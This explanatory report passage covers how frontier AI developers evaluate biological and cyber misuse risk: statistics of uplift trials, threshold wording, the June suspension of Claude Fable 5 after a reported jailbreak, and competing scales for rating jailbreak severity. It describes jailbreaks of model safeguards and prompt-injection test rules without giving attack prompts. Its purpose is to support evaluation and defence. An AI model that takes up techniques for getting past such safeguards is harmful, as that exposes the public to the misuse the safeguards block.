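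Researchers must then translate the result into real-world risk, and the Frontier Model Forum reports no consensus on how to do so. One approach is to combine the measured uplift with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed outside the laboratory. Another is to ask forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a trial found a fivefold uplift. The predicted increase in risk may be smaller than the uplift because an attack requires more than laboratory success.

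The Forum describes these studies as "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests using them periodically to estimate the general level of risk, then applying the result to similar models.

### Why developers depart from the usual order

The obvious order is to start with the assessment that takes the fewest resources and end with the most realistic one. A relative assessment may be enough for Heron Lite. If it isn't, the developer looks for a bottleneck that the model can't overcome. If none remains, the developer runs a simulation to estimate the risk and check whether the planned safeguards are adequate.

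The Frontier Model Forum presents this order as a conceptual guide and says that developers often run assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them, partly because later assessments can improve earlier ones. If a simulation showed that novices benefit only from models that score above 70% on a benchmark, for instance, the developer could then use that score as the threshold in its bottleneck assessments. A new ability may also justify skipping a stage. For example, a model that can help with laboratory work by interpreting video might need thorough testing even if its benchmark scores are below the frontier.

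Another reason is that a long trial doesn't fit between the end of training and a planned release. The boundary between the last two types is also unclear. The Forum gives novices' laboratory skills as an example of a bottleneck, but it also gives a trial of novices doing laboratory tasks as an example of a threat simulation.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect simply because it is too small. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with web search alone, and access to a model would raise this to 40%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

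n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, so the trial needs about 80 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 per group.

With 15 people per group, the chance of detecting the rise to 40% falls to about 22%, or about 11% with Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that suits small samples. Even if the results matched the true rates exactly, with three successes out of 15 and six out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 12 points worse to 52 points better.

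A result that isn't significant in such a trial is therefore only weak evidence that the model gives no help. Such a result is about 95% likely if the model gives no help, and still about 78% likely if it doubles the success rate. The invented Heron trial, with 30 people per group, would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a doubling.

RAND's 2024 study of attack planning was this small. It had 15 teams in total and found no significant difference between those with and without a model, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). RAND scored the teams' plans instead of counting successes, so the calculation above doesn't apply exactly, but a study of that size could easily have missed a moderate effect.

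### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, both of which could use the internet. The 77 people in one group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the other 76, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

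Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous exchanges, so the trial was closer to a test of capability than of the finished products. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

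The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial nevertheless had too little power. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. This is fewer than in the example above because they expected a slightly larger difference and used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The tasks proved much harder than they had expected. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the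 rate without them.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but they can't rule out a smaller one that matters.

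The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Newer models may also help more, and four came out during the trial.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

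Results from computer-based tasks look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tasks even experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A developer that relied on computer-based studies would reach a more worrying conclusion than one that relied on laboratory studies.

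A shortage of skilled staff may be a bigger obstacle to more laboratory trials than money. This one took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A benchmark is cheap to reuse, but models often surpass experts on it within months. Adding another model to a trial is also fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

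### Abilities, outcomes and what remains after safeguards

Thresholds link assessments to decisions. The Frontier Model Forum discusses them in its February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold, used in EU and US state law, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Capability and outcome-based thresholds fall between these two, and most developers use capability thresholds.

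An enabling capability threshold describes something the model can do. For Heron, it might be the ability to diagnose failed virology experiments as well as someone with a PhD. An outcome-based threshold describes a harmful event and how much the model would contribute to it. For Heron, the event might be a small group of novices producing a biological weapon with the model's help. A bottleneck assessment fits an enabling capability threshold more naturally, and a threat simulation fits an outcome-based one.

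The Forum's terminology is confusing here because "outcome-based" and "outcome-focused" mean different things. In the biosafety brief, "outcome-based" refers to what a threshold describes. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) uses "outcome-focused" to refer to the stage at which the developer applies a threshold. It uses the term for "acceptable development or deployment thresholds", which concern whether the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place, and contrasts these with enabling capability thresholds.

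If Heron can diagnose failed experiments like an expert, it crosses the enabling capability threshold, and the developer adds refusal training and filters. The developer then applies the deployment threshold by asking whether the product is safe enough to release with these safeguards. A model can therefore cross the enabling capability threshold and still be acceptable to deploy.

### How much help is "significant"?

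The Forum's members largely agree on a biological threshold. In May 2025, all six frameworks broadly treated a model as dangerous if it significantly helped people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use biological weapons, compared with other available resources. Their wording differed in ways that affect where the threshold lies.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | How much | Compared with |
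|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | "material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | "significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex workflows | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
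| Microsoft ("critical" level) | A low-skilled actor | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Current tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

Even the levels are hard to match across companies. OpenAI puts help for novices at "high", below its top level, "critical". Microsoft puts help for a low-skilled person at "critical" but help for someone with a technical education at "high". Whether the two companies agree depends on which of Microsoft's two categories OpenAI's novice more closely resembles.

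The comparison in the last column can determine the result. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a task today, each new model adds four percentage points, and a developer considers a rise of ten points significant. If the developer compares each model with the best tools already available, it will never see a rise of more than four points, whereas keeping today's baseline would show a rise of 12 points by the third model. A moving baseline can therefore hide a gradual increase in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

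A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It can hold back a careful developer while competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards, and it becomes less realistic as other tools improve. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two approaches. Both measured capability against a fixed year, but each could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, as long as its own stayed stronger than the competitor's.

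The baseline also affects what a trial can show. Active Site compared people who had models from several companies with people who had no AI tools. The group without AI tools is close to a baseline from before such models were common, but the comparison can't show what one new model adds to those already available.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) found a similar pattern in computer security. Members' frameworks typically contained versions of two thresholds. The first, as in biology, is that an AI system significantly helps people with limited expertise. The second is that it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish without human involvement. The Forum classified five members' cyber thresholds as capability thresholds. It classified Meta's as outcome-based because Meta describes events such as the automated compromise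 of a well-protected corporate network.

The autonomy threshold is easier to test in one respect, because evaluators don't need a control group and can watch whether an agent completes an attack on a test network. But they still have to decide how well defended the network should be. OpenAI's "high" level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", while Meta specifies a network that follows best practice. The Forum found limited agreement on what best practice is. Test networks also tend to lack human defenders, so an agent that succeeds on one may do worse against a real network.

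Neither the biosafety brief nor the cyber report settled how much help to non-experts counts as "significant". In both documents, the Frontier Model Forum noted that developers must use their own judgement and that it "may be useful to establish consensus" on the term. In the cyber report, the Forum also asked, about cyberattacks specifically, whether a little help to very many novices should count as much as a lot of help to one attacker. As of September 2026, the Forum's list of publications showed no later document on thresholds.

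One member, Amazon, has defined its term "material" uplift numerically. Gupta and colleagues, led by Amazon researchers, had 527 non-experts write attack plans in four domains, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and some with only internet search. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only uplift in the radiological domain met this test, and it no longer did after Amazon added safeguards.

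This rule is much clearer than the word "material", but its result depends on the size of the study. A given rise is less likely to be statistically significant in a smaller sample, so a developer could find "no material uplift" just by recruiting fewer people. To rule out a ten-point rise, researchers would need a confidence interval whose upper end is below ten points. If the true success rate were 20% in both groups, they would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

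Whether a result meets a limit can also depend on whether the limit is set in percentage points or as a multiple of the success rate. The published counts from the Active Site trial are compatible with a rise of at most about seven percentage points, so the result would satisfy a limit of ten points. But the counts are also compatible with a success rate up to 2.6 times as high, so the result would not satisfy a limit set at a doubling.

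## A common scale for rating jailbreaks

A developer that adds safeguards against a dangerous capability must still decide what to do when someone gets past them. Some jailbreaks unlock one minor behaviour, while others unlock nearly everything the developer wanted to block. In early 2026, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to describe the difference. That June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and two of Anthropic's models went offline for nearly three weeks.

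### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

Two days later, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and both companies belong to the Forum.

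On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

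### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, meaning that it unlocked a specific behaviour rather than a wide range. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

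Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the finding and believed the model's guardrails could be removed. The privacy association IAPP reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the issue "serious" but said it should be easy to resolve.

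The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with an outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Researchers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, however, and on 26 June *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, described the jailbreak's severity as still contested.

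Part of this dispute was about what to measure. Officials stressed absolute risk, meaning what someone could get Fable 5 to do, while Anthropic stressed marginal risk, arguing that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A shared scale could settle that kind of disagreement by fixing in advance which kind of risk to measure. It couldn't settle whether the technique worked more widely than Anthropic had seen, since that is a question of fact.

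A scale would also have done little about the other grievances. Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem, but a source close to the company told Axios that it had not (*They screwed us*, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry behind the order, that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.

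### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It applies only to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
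| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | It is already public |

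Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert in computer security, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled someone must be with language models to get that output. A jailbreak might produce excellent attack code but work only for a few people who are very good at prompting.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the draft's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and one that produces an attack example common in tutorials is rated CJS-0.

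Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores suits such a scale because the scores act like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. If each point meant a threefold increase in danger, for example, a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as dangerous.

On a logarithmic scale, a score of zero means multiplying by one, so adding the scores cannot show that a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing. A public, easy technique that worked on many tasks would score points on three axes even if its output were already in textbooks. The draft therefore rates any jailbreak with zero capability gain as CJS-0, without further scoring.

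This makes the difference between zero and one on capability gain the most important on the scale. An assessor who gives a one adds the points from the other three axes, while an assessor who gives a zero does not. Two assessors who differ by a single point on this axis could therefore end up more than one level apart.

The calculated level is a floor. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it:

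- The jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in the near term.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed problems.

The rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing for a lower one, but the company can still choose low scores before the level is calculated. A zero on capability gain is enough to produce the lowest level.

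By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak's capability gain would be zero or close to it, because weaker models could do the same things. The draft thus gives the most weight to the argument Anthropic had made against the government. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and the Forum had recommended considering marginal risk two years earlier. The rule also gives the two sides a narrower question, which they can test by running the same tasks on other models.

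### Why the same behaviour can get a different rating

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model that month and using it to discover the flaw when no other tool could. That jailbreak is severe because the capability gain is large. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

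This is reasonable for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it means a rating is valid only for a particular date, and a series of low ratings doesn't show that misuse of models is becoming less dangerous. A moving baseline can hide "risk creep" here, as it can with capability thresholds.

The rating also depends on other companies' safeguards. Anthropic counts publicly available AI models among an attacker's existing tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found wide differences in how well frontier models resist jailbreaks. A poorly protected model from one company can therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak in another company's model. The lower rating may accurately describe the marginal risk, but it gives a careful developer less reason to fix the problem.

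### The Forum's Version 1.0

In November 2026, the Forum released Version 1.0 of its own framework. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, describes a "tiered assessment methodology" with four categories that closely match Anthropic's. Capability gain keeps its name, breadth of capability gain becomes "capability scope", ease of weaponization becomes "ease of deployment", and discoverability becomes "ease of discovery". The announcement doesn't specify whether a zero on capability gain still ends the scoring or whether assessors can still raise a level but not lower it.

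Some of the new names are no clearer than the old ones. In AI, "deployment" usually means releasing a model, but here it means how easily someone can use a jailbreak. "Scope" already has a different meaning in software vulnerability scoring, where it refers to whether a flaw affects components beyond the one that contains it.

A more important change is that an industry body now maintains the scale. Anthropic wrote the July draft while its own model was at the centre of the dispute. The announcement of version 1.0 includes supportive statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta, the Forum's sixth member. OpenAI was not among the partners that Anthropic had named in July.

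The Forum calls the framework preliminary and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. It will review them with its members before publishing an update. It also plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks to see whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and whether the ratings "reflect meaningful differences in risk".

### Whether different assessors would agree

The best evidence on that question comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic took as a model. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses values for eight characteristics of a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical".

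In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work. They randomly assigned each person to one of two groups, and each group rated four security problems. They focused on three characteristics that experts had told them were hard to judge.

People often disagreed on those. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said that an attacker would exploit it over a network and 30% said locally. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% said over a network and 60% said locally. Agreement was worst on scope, where roughly 60% chose one answer and 40% the other for each of the five flaws that the researchers examined. With a 60–40 split, two randomly chosen people have a 52% chance of agreeing (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected if they chose between the two answers by tossing a coin.

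Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, using the same descriptions. Of these participants, 68% put at least one problem in a different severity band. Overall, 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed band.

These figures probably overstate the usual level of disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose difficult characteristics for the main survey, and for the follow-up they favoured flaws that people had rated inconsistently the first time. But the flaws were of common types, including the two most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2022 list.

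Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents as they worked did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. One participant admitted to choosing a value arbitrarily because it produced a low overall score. A company could do the same to get around the rule against lowering a jailbreak's level.

Two of the problems in the survey were weaknesses that can make an attack easier but can't cause damage alone. CVSS prescribes a severity of "none" when a flaw causes no damage, but only 9% of the people who rated one of these weaknesses and 7% of those who rated the other arrived at "none". If assessors of jailbreaks are equally reluctant to give a zero, the zero rule will seldom apply. If only some are reluctant, the same jailbreak could get very different levels.

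Official ratings also differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared ratings of 44,180 vulnerabilities in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other organisations that issue their own scores. For 194 of the 266 organisations (73%), the rating of the typical vulnerability differed from the government's on at least one characteristic, though this doesn't always change the final band.

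Some of these differences were human error, but the experts the researchers consulted considered others justified. The type of organisation affected how often its scores diverged and in which direction. This matters for jailbreaks because a developer and an outside researcher may judge the same finding differently. Zhang and colleagues also found that consistency had improved since 2025.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports an encouraging result from AI security. One person used a scale for AI vulnerabilities to rate threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight others from universities and industry practised on two examples, then applied the same scale. They judged 21 factors for each threat instead of choosing a severity band directly. The band resulting from their answers matched the first person's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

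Practice examples and a mechanical calculation may explain part of that success. But the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is high if most threats fall into the same band. The study also covered only one payment system, and its raters had no commercial stake in the ratings.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's capability gain can fall within weeks when a new model comes out. By contrast, a CVSS base score describes qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, so two people should reach the same score even if they work a year apart. To test fairly whether assessors agree on a jailbreak's score, the Forum would have to give them all the same date and the same list of existing tools. That would hide a likely source of disagreement in practice, since a company might know of a tool that an outside assessor doesn't. The Forum could measure the effect by running the test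 twice, once with a list and once without.

### Criticism from outside

Agreement wouldn't make a scale useful if it measured the wrong thing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in a security newsletter, points out that Anthropic's four axes leave out where a model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

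CVSS has the same weakness. Its base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and adopted a method that considers these circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects that companies using AI will likewise have to adjust jailbreak ratings to their own systems, and doubts that most will.

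This criticism is fair, though it applies less to a developer deciding how to respond to a jailbreak across all its customers. The developer can't know every customer's setup, so it needs a rating for the technique itself. But customers or governments might then use that rating for decisions it doesn't fit.

A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS suggested judging jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, with CAISI and the NSA as the assessors. Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes. The exception is depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through long conversations and extended work by an agent. That distinction could matter a good deal as companies give agents longer tasks.

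A scale from 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, differs more. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% output quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could already do, so a jailbreak that works everywhere but produces only common knowledge could score highly with 0DIN and still be rated CJS-0.

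*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with several other vulnerability scoring systems and found almost no agreement beyond chance, partly because the systems measure different things, such as severity and the likelihood of an attack. Someone who hears that a jailbreak is "high" severity would likewise need to know which scale the speaker used. The Forum's framework will reduce that confusion only if others adopt it.

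Critics also object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave says that companies listened to his organisation but disputed its severity ratings. They support Anthropic's draft and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks, but they want an independent body to do the grading.

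Resilient Cyber raises a related objection to the scale's ownership, because the companies that maintain it also make the models it rates. The newsletter would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP, a security non-profit with its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, maintain it. The newsletter's author acknowledges a bias as a founding member of the OWASP scoring project. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

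## Does shared vocabulary make results comparable?

The Forum's work on terminology depends on an argument that its publications only sketch. In its 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum reasoned that a common understanding of evaluations would make it easier to "learn from and build on early efforts". That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Developers use different terms for their evaluations.
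2. The differences make it harder to compare results and learn from them.
3. Once developers agree on terms, they will apply them in the same way.
4. Their reports will disclose enough for readers to check that they have.

The Forum explicitly says that terms differ, but it doesn't argue that developers will use agreed terms consistently or that their reports will let anyone check whether they do.

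### Where different terms cause trouble

Forum members describe risk in different terms, so a reader has to learn each company's grading system before comparing results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit grades AI companies on safety, summarises how four members judged the chemical and biological risks of recent models. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed a threshold called "CB1". OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" but below "Critical". Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below "CBRN Uplift Level 1". Meta found that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold without safeguards and was "moderate or lower" with them.

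Different names can also hide similar work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's tests for "cooperation with human misuse" broadly matched its own work on "disallowed content". An outsider who saw only the two names might not realize that the work was similar.

Inconsistent terms do make evaluation results harder to compare, but so do differences in procedures and measuring instruments. The Forum's taxonomy is mostly an agreement on words. Two clinics may both define a fever as a temperature above 38°C, but one may measure it under the arm and the other under the tongue. Even if both measure under the tongue, one thermometer may read half a degree high.

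### Three institutes, one model, different scores

An exercise in late 2024 shows how far apart results can be when nobody disagrees about words. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), government institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Their scores, in per cent, were:

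| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after the institutes compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Their results differed because of the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and the limits on the text's length. A model that reasons correctly but reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit. The institutes found the cause only after exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together.

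The institutes deliberately ran the reading test in different ways. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Neither institute had made a mistake, and a shared definition of "benchmark" would not have changed either score.

In a later exercise on AI agents, nine participants had to agree on far more in advance for "safe" to have one meaning within the exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent passes if it refuses outright when a user asks for something harmful, but it fails if it refuses the whole of a harmless request when the danger comes from an instruction hidden in a file. The organisers also wrote the agents'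 simulated tools by hand, because a language model imitating the tools would have given different agents different outputs.

Two tests can both report a "safety pass rate" without their results being comparable. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the highest pass rate for any language was about 57% in an exercise that tested agents, compared with about 99% in an earlier one that used conversations. The models and data also differed, so the format may not explain the whole drop. But someone who saw only the two rates would have no reason to suspect that the tests measured different things.

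### Two "maximal capability evaluations"

One of the taxonomy's central terms, "maximal capability evaluation", has the same problem. The Forum lets evaluators use any tools that fit the threat model, but it doesn't specify which tools they must use, how many attempts the model gets, or how to score the answers.

Suppose Heron's developer and the developer of a rival model, Kestrel, both run a maximal capability evaluation with the same 100 virology questions. To isolate the effect of procedure, assume the models are equally able. Without tools, each model always gets 20 of the questions right, has a 25% chance of getting each of another 40 right, and never gets the remaining 40 right.

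Heron's developer allows one attempt, provides no tools and accepts only complete answers. Kestrel's developer makes three different choices, which add up as follows:

| Procedure | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's test | 20 + 40 × 0.25 | 30% |
| Five attempts, with credit if any is right | 20 + 40 × (1 − 0.75⁵) | 51% |
| Also web search, which gives a 25% chance on ten questions that were impossible | 20 + 50 × (1 − 0.75⁵) | 58% |
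| Also lenient marking, which gives credit for incomplete answers to ten more | 30 + 50 × (1 − 0.75⁵) | 68% |

One company reports 30% for Heron and the other reports 68% for Kestrel, although the two models are equally able. A weaker model could even score higher. If Kestrel always failed ten of the questions that Heron always gets right, it would be the weaker model but would still score 58%.

Neither company has misused the term, and each could defend its choices. Five attempts are little help to a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but they may help someone who can check the answers in a laboratory. Strict marking makes sense if one missing detail would ruin the experiment.

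Something similar happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the research group behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Only the harder version suggests that the newer model was clearly better at this work. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

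Companies could agree on a procedure as well as a term, but a test that treats two models identically may not find the maximum score for either, since instructions that get the best out of Heron may not suit Kestrel. The three institutes faced this trade-off with their reading test, and one of their remedies was to report the range of scores that different prompting strategies produced. A developer could likewise publish both a score from a standard procedure, for comparison with other models, and the highest score it got by any means.

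### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A shared test is useful only if it measures what it is meant to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. A benchmark of "reasoning" has low construct validity if models do well on it for some reason other than being good at reasoning, such as having seen the questions during training.

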